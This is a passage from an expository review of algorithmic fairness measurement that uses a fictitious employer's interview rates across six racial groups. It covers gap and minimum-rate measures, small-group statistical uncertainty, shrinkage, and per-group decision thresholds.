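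This is a good reason to use the weighting when searching through thousands of possible groups. It is a weaker reason when the employer chose six groups in advance, because uncertainty about 50 people's treatment does not make that treatment less important. The employer can use an unweighted measure and report the uncertainty separately.

### The case for the largest gap

Many researchers extend a two-group measure by taking the highest rate minus the lowest. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* does this, as does *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) for a collection of face photographs with more than two groups. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, instead divide the lowest rate by the highest, which gives 0.59 for the employer. They argue that the worst case is easy to understand and reveals disparities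 that other measures miss, but warn that combining attributes produces very small groups. Samples with such small groups also tend to overstate the largest gap.

Grazioso and colleagues defend using the largest gap on ethical grounds. They cite the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that social and economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged. From this they infer that a system is only as acceptable as its treatment of the most disadvantaged group. Their measure is the largest gap between any two groups on any possible outcome.

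The argument supports looking at the worst-off group, but not measuring a gap. The gap also depends on the best-placed group, so the employer can reduce it by cancelling Asian applicants' interviews. Moving 28 of those interviews to White applicants would keep the total at 2,870 and cut the gap from 14 points to 10.5, but the Native American rate would still be 20%. Han, Baldwin and Cohn associate Rawls with maximizing the lowest score and treat gaps as a measure of equality between groups instead. A better defence of using the largest gap is that capping it limits every pairwise disparity, without anyone having to decide which group is privileged.

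The experiments by Grazioso and colleagues also do not show whether to take a maximum or a mean across six races, because the distortions they measured came from merging outcomes, not groups. In one comparison by sex, which had only two groups, the disparity was 0.32 when they kept three outcomes separate and 0.02 when they trained a model on one outcome against the other two. This is strong evidence against merging outcomes.

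### Raising the lowest rate

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, object to measuring fairness by gaps at all. They worry about levelling down, which means achieving equality by making better-placed groups worse off without helping anyone. In their example from US law, Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools after a court ordered the city to desegregate them, and the Supreme Court upheld the closure in 1971.

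They propose a minimum rate constraint instead:

r(a) ≥ m for every group a

On the Adult income data, enforcing demographic parity between women and men more strictly lowered the men's selection rate. Raising a minimum selection rate instead increased the women's rate until it matched the men's, after which both rose together. This reduced accuracy, since reaching a given level of equality without levelling down usually means more wrong decisions.

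Their example has two groups, but the constraint extends to six without choosing a reference group or average. If the employer set the minimum at 26%, it would interview 26 more Black applicants and three more Native American applicants. The largest gap would fall from 14 points to 8, and nobody would lose an interview.

This works only if the employer can hold 29 extra interviews. If the total is fixed, other groups must give up those interviews, and the constraint does not determine which groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that taking something from an advantaged group can be justified when resources are scarce. Their objection is strongest in cases such as cancer screening, where missing more cancers in men does not help women. A minimum rate also sets no upper limit, so the employer could satisfy it while selecting 60% of Asian applicants.

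A related goal, minimax fairness, applies the same idea to errors by choosing the model whose highest group error rate is as low as possible. But some groups' outcomes are harder to predict than others'. If one group's outcomes are largely random, that group will have the highest error rate under any model, and minimax fairness can reduce accuracy for other groups in exchange for tiny gains for that one.

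Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026), in *Maximin Relative Improvement*, compare several versions of this goal. One alternative, minimax regret, looks at how far each group's error is above the lowest that group could have. Their own proposal looks at the share of the possible improvement that each group receives:

ρ(a) = (baseline error − actual error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

Improvement is measured from a baseline, which is a simple prediction such as the average income for everyone. A test on incomes in North Dakota compared minimax regret with maximizing the smaller of the two groups' shares of their possible improvement. It used age to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers. Non-white workers had about ten times as much possible improvement as white workers. Minimax regret gave non-white workers 82% of their possible improvement but left white workers worse off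 than the baseline, at −74%. Maximizing the smaller share gave both groups 57%.

With two groups, this method normally equalizes the shares. With more groups, several models can tie on the worst-off group while treating the others very differently. The same problem arises with selection rates, where transferring 39 interviews from Black to White applicants leaves the lowest rate at 20%. Han, Banerjee and Sun describe a remedy called leximin. Among the models that are best for the worst-off group, it picks those that are best for the second worst-off, and so on. Leximin ranks the employer's original decisions above the transfer because the second-lowest rate is 24% under the original decisions and 21% after the transfer.

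### Reporting every group

Another option is to publish all six rates without summarizing them. Han, Baldwin and Cohn offer some support for this. They present results for two models that predict people's professions from biographies, and find it hard to reduce the results across several demographic groups and professions to a number that shows which model is fairer. They still recommend using a summary, but with a checklist of what researchers should report: the size of every group, the rate they measured, whether they used scores, gaps or ratios, and how and why they combined them.

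A full table is a good choice when the aim is to inform people. A reader can calculate every measure in this section from six rates and six group sizes, but cannot recover the rates from a single figure such as 3.9 points. The table also shows which groups are worse off. However, it does not rank the models. An employer choosing between 13 models would have to compare 78 selection rates, and could easily justify the model it already preferred by pointing to whichever groups did well. Software that trains a model under a constraint also needs a precise rule, which a table does not provide.

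A reasonable compromise is to choose one measure before seeing the results, use it to select the model, and still publish the full table. For this employer, the lowest rate and the largest gap are useful together, because cancelling interviews can narrow the gap without raising the lowest rate. Neither measure reflects changes among the middle groups, so the employer should also check the size-weighted mean.

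### What common software calculates

People who do not choose a measure get their software's default. Fairlearn's demographic parity difference is by default the highest selection rate minus the lowest, but users can instead choose the largest difference between any group's rate and the overall rate. For equalized odds, Fairlearn calculates the largest gaps between groups in true positive rate and in false positive rate, and by default returns the larger of the two. Grazioso and colleagues' library, FairMetrics, also uses the largest gap.

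In IBM's AI Fairness 360, the user names privileged and unprivileged groups. The toolkit pools the people in each set and subtracts the privileged rate from the unprivileged rate. Aequitas, an auditing toolkit from the University of Chicago, compares each group with a reference group, which can be the user's choice, the largest group, or the group with the lowest value.

| Tool and setting | Result for the employer |
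|---|---|
| Fairlearn, default | 14 points |
| Fairlearn, compared with the overall rate | 8.7 points |
| FairMetrics | 14 points |
| AI Fairness 360, White as privileged | −3.25 points |
| Aequitas, largest group as reference | Ratios from 0.67 to 1.13 |

The same change can narrow the gap in one tool and widen it in the other. If the employer cancels the 28 interviews with Asian applicants, Fairlearn's default gap falls from 14 points to 10. In AI Fairness 360, the gap between White applicants and everyone else widens from 3.25 points to 3.95, because Asian applicants belong to the unprivileged group.

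## Measuring balance when some groups are very small

The measures in the previous section treat the Native American selection rate of 20% as exact, although it comes from only 50 applicants. If the employer had selected five more of them, the rate would have been 30%, the same as for White applicants. Five more selections among the 6,000 White applicants would have raised their rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

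The 20% figure is exact as a record of what happened. It becomes uncertain when someone uses it to judge the selection process, for example to predict how the same software will treat next year's Native American applicants, because the 50 applicants are then a small sample.

### How much chance moves a selection rate

Suppose the process selects each member of a group with probability r. A single decision is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, so its variance is r(1 − r). For n independent decisions, the variance of the selection rate is r(1 − r)/n, and the typical error, called the standard error, is the square root:

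SE = √(r(1 − r) / n)

Halving the error therefore takes four times as many people. If every group had a true rate of 28.7%, the employer's overall rate, the standard errors would be:

| Group | Applicants | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| White | 6,000 | 0.6 |
| Hispanic | 1,800 | 1.1 |
| Black | 1,300 | 1.3 |
| Asian | 700 | 1.7 |
| Two or more races | 150 | 3.7 |
| Native American | 50 | 6.4 |

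About 95% of samples have a rate within two standard errors of the true rate. That range is 27.6% to 29.8% for White applicants and 16% to 41% for Native American applicants.

Chance also creates gaps between groups that the process treats identically. The difference between two independent rates has a standard error of √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that. If the true rates are equal, the average gap would be 0.7 points between 5,000 women and 5,000 men, and 5.1 points between Native American and White applicants. The largest gap among the 15 pairs formed by the six racial groups would average nearly eight points. An even-handed employer would thus report a racial gap about ten times its gender gap, just because some of the racial groups are small.

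The employer's actual gap is 14 points, and chance alone does not explain it. A chi-squared test, which adds up how far all six groups are from a common rate, gives a result that would occur less than once in a million times if the true rates were equal. But Native American applicants, who have the lowest rate, contribute only 5% of the test statistic, so almost all the evidence that race matters comes from the larger groups.

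### Why summary measures overstate disparity

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) shows that common summary measures computed from a sample are too high on average. If two groups have the same true rate, the observed difference between them is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and these errors average out to zero. But a fairness measure usually takes the absolute value, which makes the negative errors positive, so they no longer cancel. This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a convex function, such as the absolute value or the square, is at least as large as the function of the average.

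For the variance of the group rates, the size of the error has a simple formula:

expected variance of observed rates = variance of true rates + average squared standard error

For measures without such a formula, Lum and colleagues used a simulation. They divided 5,000 people into 5 to 150 equal groups, spaced the groups' true rates evenly between a lower limit and 90%, and drew 1,000 random samples for each setting. They tested six measures, including the largest difference, the largest ratio and the mean distance from the average. All six gave values that were too high, and the error grew with the number of groups because each group had fewer people.

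This makes comparisons between attributes unreliable. A company that compares its model's performance across 40 languages and 15 age groups may find more disparity by language than by age even if the true disparities are identical. It might then work on the wrong problem and give up some of the model's accuracy to do so.

Given the formula for the variance, we can correct the observed variance by subtracting the average squared standard error, an estimator the statistician William Cochran used in 1954. The employer's six rates have a sample variance of 23.6 squared percentage points, with the sum of squared deviations divided by five. The average squared standard error is 8.6, so the corrected variance is 15.0, and the standard deviation falls from 4.9 percentage points to 3.9. The 50 Native American applicants account for more than 60% of the correction.

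The correction is easy to calculate but has several limits. It works only for the variance, so an employer that has committed to using the largest gap as its measure can't use it. Random error can make the result negative, in which case Lum and colleagues set it to zero, so a zero is weak evidence that the groups are equal. The correction also needs an estimate of each standard error, and the usual estimate is unreliable for rates near 0 or 1. If the employer had selected none of the 50 Native American applicants, r(1 − r)/n would be zero, as if a rate based on 50 people had no random error.

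Calculating a confidence interval for the corrected variance is even harder. A common method is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed data and recalculates the measure each time. But each new sample adds its own random error to the error already in the data. In simulations with 100 groups, intervals that should have contained the true variance 95% of the time did so only 60% to 68% of the time when the groups' true rates differed, and never when the true rates were equal. After almost twice the squared standard error was subtracted from the variance calculated in each bootstrap sample, the intervals contained the true value 93% to nearly 100% of the time.

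Lum and colleagues applied both versions to a model trained on the Adult income data, with five racial groups, eight age groups and the 40 combinations of the two. The true positive rate seemed to differ clearly by race and by age without the correction, but once they applied it, they could not rule out that the groups' underlying rates were all equal.

### When eight people decide whether a constraint works

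Small groups can also reverse the apparent effect of a fairness constraint. Narla tested ThresholdOptimizer, a Fairlearn tool that gives each group its own cutoff score, in eight evaluations covering areas such as criminal justice, income and lending. Each evaluation used two or three kinds of model and measured the largest gap in selection rates.

The COMPAS test set of 1,235 defendants contained only seven Asian defendants and one Native American. A group of one has a selection rate of either 0 or 1, and the rate for a group of seven moves in steps of one-seventh. These small groups may explain why demographic parity seemed to backfire for a logistic regression model, widening the largest gap between racial groups from 0.545 to 0.714. The wider gap is five-sevenths, as one would expect if these two groups set it.

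Narla then repeated the calculation on groups with at least 30 test records, which removed just those eight people. The gap now narrowed, from 0.385 to 0.187. The same happened on Folktables, a collection of US census survey records, where 30 people out of 20,000 were in very small groups. For one model, a gap that had seemed to grow from 0.302 to 0.373 fell to 0.078 when only the larger groups were counted.

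Across all the evaluations, 14 combinations of model and data began with a gap above 0.2, including the five failures mentioned earlier. When the small groups were set aside, four of those failures became improvements, so 13 of the 14 combinations improved, up from nine. The fifth failure, a model of students' grades, was due to the cutoffs.

These totals overstate the evidence, because two of the eight evaluations used the same law school data and together supply five of the 14 cases. Counting those data once gives an improvement from 6 of 11 to 10 of 11, or from 7 of 12 to 11 of 12, depending on which evaluation is kept. All of the improvement comes from COMPAS and Folktables, where the count rises from 2 of 6 to 6 of 6. The before-and-after comparisons also mix two effects, because the tool chose cutoffs to maximise a different kind of accuracy from the original models.

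Still, the COMPAS result is convincing evidence that eight people had determined the answer. The improved figures exclude those eight people, so they don't show whether the constraint was good for Asian or Native American defendants. The constraint also made three of the four cases that began with a gap below 0.05 worse, so an employer whose groups are already nearly equal has less reason to expect a benefit.

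### How large a disparity must be before it shows

A group can be too small for any result to count as evidence of disadvantage. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calls this the resolution limit. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, it must reject at least six members of a group of ten before the paper's test finds a disadvantage at the usual 5% level. If it rejects half of everyone, it must reject nine of the ten. If it rejects 90%, the test can find a disadvantage only in groups of at least 35, even when every member is rejected. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) calls the sizes below such limits a "no-power zone".

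The fictitious employer rejects 71.3% of its applicants. By an ordinary exact test, which calculates probabilities directly instead of assuming a bell curve, a group of ten could never show a significant disadvantage, even if the employer rejected everyone in it. Here are the limits for larger groups, treating the overall rate of 28.7% as known:

| People in the group | Highest observed rate that is significantly low | True rate with an 80% chance of detection |
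|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | None |
| 50 | 14% | 11% |
| 150 | 21% | 18% |
| 700 | 25% | 24% |
| 1,300 | 26% | 25% |

The employer selected ten of the 50 Native American applicants, but their selection rate would be significantly low only if it had selected seven or fewer. If the process selects Native American applicants at a true rate of 20%, a test on 50 applicants would give a significantly low result only 19% of the time. An 80% chance of getting that result would require about 200 applicants, or about 470 if the group's true rate were exactly four-fifths of the overall rate.

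Equalized odds is harder to measure in a small group because its true positive rate uses only suitable applicants. If 15 of the 50 Native American applicants are suitable and the employer selects 60% of suitable applicants, the standard error of the group's true positive rate is almost 13 percentage points.

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested a fairness audit on artificial medical records, for which they knew the true disparities. The audit had a 9% chance of detecting a five-point difference in true positive rates with 500 patients per group, and a 73% chance with 8,000. Across 16 simulated diseases, the largest gap in equalized odds between age groups averaged 0.11 and was never statistically significant. But the smallest age group had so few positive cases that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more. Roy and colleagues therefore do not conclude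 that age is free of disparity, and they recommend publishing the smallest detectable gap beside the measured one. By their standard, 12 of the 15 attributes they tested had too little data to reliably detect a disparity of the size observed.

That rule makes sense for the employer too. "We found no significant disparity for Native American applicants" is much less reassuring when the reader learns that the true rate would have to be around 11% for the employer to have a good chance of detecting a disparity.

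### Crossing race with sex and age

An employer that wants to know how it treats older Black women has to cross race, sex and age, and the number of groups multiplies each time. Suppose that half of each racial group are women, and that each has the same mix of ages as the whole pool:

| Attributes crossed | Groups | Smallest group | Groups with fewer than 30 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 6 | 50 | 0 |
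| Race and sex | 12 | 25 | 2 |
| Race, sex and age | 60 | 1 | 24 |

Adding one more two-valued attribute, such as disability, would give 120 groups. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) note in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* that the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of attributes, while the number of people stays the same.

With 60 groups, the largest gap in selection rates is not a useful measure. Only one Native American woman and one Native American man among the 10,000 applicants are aged 60 or over. If the employer selects one and rejects the other, the largest gap is 100 percentage points, whatever happens to the other 9,998 applicants.

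*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) shows the same pattern in real data. Crossing race, sex, age and country of birth in the Adult data, and counting broader groups such as all women under 25, gave about 228 groups in a training set of 4,522 people. The groups had on average 20 members, five of them with high incomes. In German Credit, a standard set of 1,000 loan records, the test found on average 0.3 significant violations of equal opportunity among 31 groups, so almost any disparity there could be noise.

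Disparities may also be largest between crossed groups. In the simulations by Roy and colleagues, combinations of race and insurance had an average gap of 0.70, more than any single attribute. Yet the smallest combination had only three positive cases, and the smallest detectable gap under the formula was 1.02. Two rates cannot differ by more than 1, so no disparity between the smallest groups could have been reliably detected.

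### Minimum group sizes

The simplest remedy is to measure only groups above a certain size. Narla set the minimum at 30 records. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) required 100 records for selection rates, and at least 30 positive and 30 negative cases for error rates. The employer's 50 Native American applicants would meet Narla's minimum but not those in *Same Model, Different People*.

Neither 30 nor 100 is a natural cutoff. The standard error is still 8.3 points with 30 people and 4.5 with 100. The number of records can also overstate the number of people. One of the smallest groups in *Same Model, Different People* had 31 hospital readmissions from only 24 patients, so the records were not independent.

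A minimum size prevents absurd results such as a 100-point gap between two people, but the excluded groups lose whatever protection the measurement gave them. An employer could reject all its Native American applicants without affecting its figures. Lum and colleagues warn that leaving out small groups may further marginalise already marginalised people. New York City's rules for hiring audits, covered in a later section, allow the exclusion of groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An employer that sets a minimum should still publish how many people it left out of the measurement and how many of them it selected.

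### Intervals and exact tests

With a confidence interval, a report can include a small group and show how uncertain its result is. For a group with 10 selections out of 50, the exact 95% interval for the selection rate is 10% to 34%. The group's impact ratio of 0.59 has an approximate interval of 0.33 to 1.03, so the data are compatible with both a severe disparity and no disparity. For women, the ratio is 0.89 and its interval of 0.83 to 0.94 is entirely above four-fifths.

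Ferrara and colleagues use the usual bell-curve formula when there are at least 30 selections and 30 rejections both inside and outside the group. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which starts from a neutral assumption about the rates, updates it with the observed counts and draws thousands of plausible values for the gap. If the middle 95% of those values excludes zero, they report a violation. They would use the Bayesian method for Native American applicants, who have only ten selections.

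They compared their test with a fixed limit of ten percentage points on 20 random splits of the COMPAS data into training and test sets. For one small group, the fixed limit signalled a violation in about half the splits, while their test gave the same result every time. The fixed limit also missed smaller but well-supported disparities in large groups.

*Same Model, Different People* repeated fairness audits of the same models under different numerical settings. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose interval contained the threshold changed, while none of the 43 whose interval excluded it did. The verdicts share records, so they are not 60 independent tests, but an auditor can reasonably treat a verdict as unsettled when its interval contains the threshold.

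With enough people, even a trivial gap becomes significant in a test against zero. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) instead tests whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance chosen beforehand. With a tolerance of five points, the employer's 3.25-point gap between White applicants and everyone else is real but acceptable. For Native American applicants, the interval runs from about 18 points below everyone else's rate to four points above it, so the employer can't show whether the disparity exceeds five points. When a group is small, the side with the burden of proof will nearly always fail, whether critics must prove unfairness or the employer must prove fairness.

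### Correcting for many comparisons

The false alarms that worried the company's expert in *Karlo* can also arise with race. If all six groups had the same true rate, testing all 15 pairs at the 5% level would still give 0.75 significant differences on average. The expert's remedy, the Bonferroni correction, is the strictest in common use.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is more lenient. It is meant to limit the share of false alarms among the results an auditor reports. For each test, the auditor calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the true rates were equal. If there are m tests, the auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/m, the second with 2 × 5%/m, and so on. The last p-value below its limit is significant, and so are all those before it.

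Suppose the employer compares each racial group with everyone else, which makes six tests. The p-values for White, Hispanic, Black and Asian applicants are all below 0.006 and remain significant under either correction. The p-value for Native American applicants is 0.21, which is not significant even without a correction.

The correction doesn't change the results for the large groups here, but it makes a disparity harder to detect for the small group. To be significant under Bonferroni, the Native American rate would have to be 10% or lower instead of 14%. With 60 crossed groups, the standard would be even stricter. An employer can limit this effect by choosing the few most important comparisons in advance and using the other tests only to find problems to investigate.

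*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* builds uncertainty into the summary measure itself. Each group's score is the distance from zero to the nearer end of its interval, or zero if the interval contains zero. Black applicants are 5.4 points behind everyone else, with an interval from 2.9 to 7.9 points, so they would score 2.9. Native American applicants would score zero, the same as a group with perfect parity. The paper acknowledges that a real disparity in a small group can therefore go uncounted, and that a model trained to reduce the score would do little to correct it. It also gives evidence that penalising disparities whether or not they are significant can make predictions worse. Training this way on German Credit raised log loss, a measure of prediction error, from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is what a model would score by giving everyone a 50% chance.

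### Shrinking small groups' rates towards the average

Intervals describe uncertainty but still leave the employer with an implausible best guess for a sparse group. Shrinkage replaces each group's rate with a weighted average of that rate and the overall one:

shrunken rate = w × group's rate + (1 − w) × overall rate, where w = n / (n + λ)

*MESD* (2026) uses this weight to compare how stable a model's explanations are across small groups. The number λ controls how much data from other groups count. One way to choose it is to divide r(1 − r) by the variance of the true rates. With the corrected variance of 15.0 calculated above, λ is about 136, so for a group of 136 people, the group's own rate and the overall rate would get equal weight.

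| Group | Observed rate | Weight on own data | Shrunken rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 30.0% | 0.98 | 30.0% |
| Hispanic | 26.0% | 0.93 | 26.2% |
| Black | 24.0% | 0.91 | 24.4% |
| Asian | 34.0% | 0.84 | 33.1% |
| Two or more races | 28.0% | 0.52 | 28.3% |
| Native American | 20.0% | 0.27 | 26.4% |

The largest gap falls from 14 points to 8.7 and is now between Asian and Black applicants. This is probably a better guide for planning than the raw table, because the gap affects 1,300 people and the evidence for it is strong.

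However, shrinkage assumes that the small group resembles the others, which is what a fairness audit is supposed to check. If the employer had rejected all 50 Native American applicants, the same weights would give them a shrunken rate of 21%. Shrunken estimates are more accurate on average across groups, but they are least accurate for a group that really is treated differently. Němeček and colleagues point out a related problem with a measure that adds imaginary prior observations to each group. When there are many protected attributes, those observations can determine the result. The employer should therefore show the raw counts next to any shrunken rates.

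For crossed groups, a regression can borrow information more selectively. It might assume that being a woman changes the selection rate by a similar amount in every racial group. With six races and two sexes, the employer would then estimate seven numbers instead of 12, and the estimate for a small group of Native American women would also use data from other women and from Native American men. Multilevel models combine this with shrinkage, by letting each crossed group depart from the pattern if it has enough data. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) found that estimates of this kind were considerably more accurate than separate ones, especially for small groups. But the simple regression would miss a disadvantage that affects only Native American women. The paper suggests looking for such cases by testing how well the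 model fits, although those tests also have little power when the group is tiny.

### Getting more data

Pooling several years of data enlarges the sample, while the other remedies make better use of the same 50 people. If the employer received 50 Native American applicants a year for four years and selected ten each time, it would have 40 selections out of 200. The interval would run from 15% to 26%, which excludes the overall rate of 28.7%, so the employer would have good evidence of a disparity.

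An employer that pools four years of data would also have to wait four years for the result. Pooling assumes that the process stayed the same, so an employer that replaced its software in the third year would be averaging two systems. A change in the racial categories on the form causes a similar problem. A rolling total over several years helps detect long-standing disparities, but it responds slowly to new ones.

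Targeted sampling helps when decisions are plentiful but checking them is expensive. To measure equalized odds, the employer might pay experts to judge which of its past applicants were suitable. If it could afford 600 reviews, a random sample would include about three Native American applicants. It could instead review all 50, along with 110 from each of the other five groups. The estimates for White applicants would become less precise, and any overall figure would need weights to restore the groups' true shares. Targeted sampling can't make the estimate of the Native American selection rate more precise, because the employer already has the decisions for all 50.

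An employer that uses automated selection can also give the software profiles of people who never applied and see whom it would select. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, developed an algorithm that chooses which profiles to test in order to estimate the largest gap among any number of groups. It concentrates on comparisons between people from different groups rather than working out the whole model. In their theory, the number of profiles needed depends mainly on how complicated those comparisons can be.

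This could considerably reduce the cost of an outside audit, but the auditor needs access to the software and a pool of realistic profiles. The profiles must represent the Native American people who might apply, and 50 past applicants provide little evidence of what those people's profiles look like. If the invented applications are unrealistic, the estimate could be very precise but wrong for real applicants. Queries also show only whom the software selects, so an auditor checking equalized odds still has to find out which applicants are suitable.

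## Enforcing parity in classifiers with many groups

Most classifiers give each person a score and select everyone above a threshold. The most direct way to equalise selection rates is to leave the scores alone and give each group its own threshold. Researchers call this postprocessing, because it happens after training.

In all the examples below, the employer's software estimates the probability that each applicant is suitable and selects everyone whose estimated probability is above 1/2. If the estimates are correct, no other rule makes fewer mistakes. The examples also assume that, near 1/2, moving the threshold by 0.01 changes any group's selection rate by one percentage point.

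### Two thresholds with one multiplier

For women and men, Zeng and colleagues show that the most accurate rule satisfying demographic parity uses these thresholds:

- men: 1/2 + t / (2 × men's share of applicants)
- women: 1/2 − t / (2 × women's share of applicants)

The multiplier t controls both thresholds. Raising it makes selection harder for men and easier for women, so men's lead in selection rate can only shrink. A program can therefore find the right t by repeatedly trying a value, checking the gap and halving the range that remains. For the employer, t is 0.017, which gives thresholds of 0.517 for men and 0.483 for women and a selection rate of 28.7% for both groups.

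New work still uses this form. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) controls all its thresholds with a single number, and for demographic parity, setting that number to zero restores the usual threshold of 1/2. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) multiplies t by (2a − 1) / πₐ, where a is 1 for one group and 0 for the other, and πₐ is the group's share. This weight is positive for the first group and negative for the second, and the formula has no value of a for a third group.

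### One threshold for each of k groups

Zeng and colleagues also prove a version for exact demographic parity among any number of groups. It selects a member of group a when

score > 1/2 + tₐ / (2pₐ), where the multipliers t₁ + t₂ + … + tₖ add up to 0

and pₐ is the group's share of applicants. Each group has its own multiplier, but because they add up to zero, only k − 1 can vary freely. This matches the k − 1 independent equations of demographic parity. *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints* (2026) arrives at the same zero-sum condition for systems that predict amounts.

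| Group | Threshold | Multiplier tₐ | Change in interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.513 | +0.0156 | −78 |
| Hispanic | 0.473 | −0.0097 | +49 |
| Black | 0.453 | −0.0122 | +61 |
| Asian | 0.553 | +0.0074 | −37 |
| Two or more races | 0.493 | −0.0002 | +1 |
| Native American | 0.413 | −0.0009 | +4 |

The multiplier is the accuracy lost by moving a group's selection rate slightly further. One percentage point of that rate is 60 White applicants but only half a Native American applicant. Dividing the multiplier by the group's share of applicants converts the accuracy lost per point into accuracy lost per person, so a tiny multiplier can move a small group's threshold a long way.

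A program can find the multipliers by guessing a common selection rate, working out the threshold that produces it in each group, and adding up the multipliers those thresholds imply. A positive total means the guess was too low. If the number of interviews is fixed at 2,870, the common rate must be 28.7% and no search is necessary. Under parity, this employer makes only about eight extra mistakes in 10,000 decisions, because everyone whose result changes has a score fairly close to 1/2.

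### Closing one gap at a time

An employer with software for two groups might try to equalise its races in pairs. Consider only the Hispanic, Black and Asian applicants, whose selection rates are 26%, 24% and 34%. The employer first equalises Hispanic and Asian applicants, then Hispanic and Black applicants, and so on, each time keeping the total number of interviews for the pair unchanged:

| Step | Hispanic | Black | Asian | Largest remaining gap |
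|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 26.0% | 24.0% | 34.0% | 10.0 points |
| Match Hispanic and Asian | 28.2% | 24.0% | 28.2% | 4.2 points |
| Match Hispanic and Black | 26.5% | 26.5% | 28.2% | 1.8 points |
| Match Hispanic and Asian again | 27.0% | 26.5% | 27.0% | 0.5 points |
| Set all three together | 26.8% | 26.8% | 26.8% | 0 |

The first step closes the eight-point gap between Hispanic and Asian applicants but widens the one between Hispanic and Black applicants from 2 points to 4.2. The second step closes that gap but reopens the one between Hispanic and Asian applicants. Here the errors shrink each time, so the employer would eventually get close to parity by alternating between the two steps.

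Solving each pair separately from the original scores doesn't work, because it gives Hispanic applicants two different thresholds when they can have only one. Parity with Asian applicants requires a Hispanic threshold of 0.478, while parity with Black applicants requires 0.508. Solving for all three groups together gives thresholds of 0.492 for Hispanic, 0.472 for Black and 0.572 for Asian applicants.

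### Allowing some tolerance

As the first section showed, keeping every group within six points of a reference group doesn't guarantee that every two groups are within six points of each other. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, use a solution from earlier work. Every two groups are within δ of each other exactly when all groups are within δ/2 of a single central value. This value can be a variable in the program, which then needs one two-sided limit per group instead of one per pair.

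With a tolerance of six points, the employer adds the fewest mistakes by keeping every rate between about 25.3% and 31.3%. This raises the Black and Native American rates to the bottom of the range, lowers the Asian rate to the top, and leaves the other three groups' rates unchanged. It moves 19 interviews, compared with 115 for exact parity, and adds about one mistake instead of eight.

### Equalized odds

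Equalized odds is harder to enforce because both the true positive rate and the false positive rate must match across groups. Each threshold gives a group one pair of rates, and choosing at random between thresholds gives the pairs in between. Exact equalized odds requires a pair that is achievable for every group.

Suppose that, with a false positive rate of 10%, an employer can select at most 70% of suitable White applicants, 60% of suitable Hispanic applicants and 45% of suitable Native American applicants. To equalise the groups at that false positive rate, it can select at most 45% of suitable applicants from each, so it would have to replace some informed decisions about White and Hispanic applicants with random ones. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, note that strict equalized odds can hold all but one group below its best accuracy in this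 way. Adding a group can only shrink the set of true and false positive rate combinations that every group can achieve. Allowing some difference between the groups' rates can remove the need for random decisions.

### Thresholds based on 50 people

The formulas require each group's scores in the whole population, but the employer would set the Native American threshold from a sample, between the 14th and 15th highest of 50 scores. Another 50 people from the same population could easily give a threshold anywhere from 0.29 to 0.54. Although the group's selection rate was almost exactly equal to everyone else's in the data used to set the threshold, the rate among its next 50 applicants could be anywhere from 11% to 47%. Jiang and Dobriban warn that threshold estimates can be very sensitive to noise, and that in small samples there may be no solution that satisfies the constraints.

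Fitting thresholds to the model's own training data makes this worse. A random forest, a model built from many decision trees, can almost memorise its training records, so its scores for them are unrealistically good. In medical survey data, Narla found that thresholds fitted to the training records increased a random forest's racial gap from 0.089 to 0.253. Thresholds fitted to separate records reduced it from 0.086 to 0.037.

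Separate thresholds mostly confine the noise to the small group, but it can spread to other groups if the model has to apply the same rule to everyone. For example, if four rejected Native American applicants went to the same college, a model could raise the group's selection rate from 20% to 28% by favouring that college, which would also change the results of everyone else who went there. A strict limit on the largest gap encourages this, because the largest gap often involves the smallest group. That gap can depend on very little data, as in Narla's COMPAS result, where eight people determined whether a constraint seemed to work.

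*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (Yang, Cisse and Koyejo, 2020) gives a theoretical version of this problem, with guarantees in which the error in a model's accuracy shrinks as the whole dataset grows, but the error in its fairness shrinks only as the smallest group grows. The employer could collect data on another 10,000 White applicants without learning any more about how its constraint affects Native American applicants.

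Their work also suggests a way to handle combinations of attributes. If the employer requires parity by race and by sex separately, the optimal rule still has a different threshold for each of the 12 combinations, but these are calculated from one multiplier per race and one per sex. The employer therefore doesn't have to fit a threshold to 25 Native American women alone. However, the rule does not guarantee parity for those women as a group, which is the gerrymandering problem described earlier.

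### A comparison of 11,000 models

Group thresholds are simple, and hundreds of papers have proposed methods meant to improve on them. Some methods alter the training data and others build fairness into training. Cruz and Hardt tested whether these methods do better than group thresholds when the goal is equalized odds. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets of 49,000 to 2.3 million records each, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method, including four with no fairness method.

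Such comparisons are often misleading, because one method may start from a more accurate model or stop at a higher level of disparity. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt reset every trained model's group thresholds for accuracy alone, a step they call unprocessing. They then took the most accurate resulting model and adjusted its thresholds to meet each level of equalized odds in turn.

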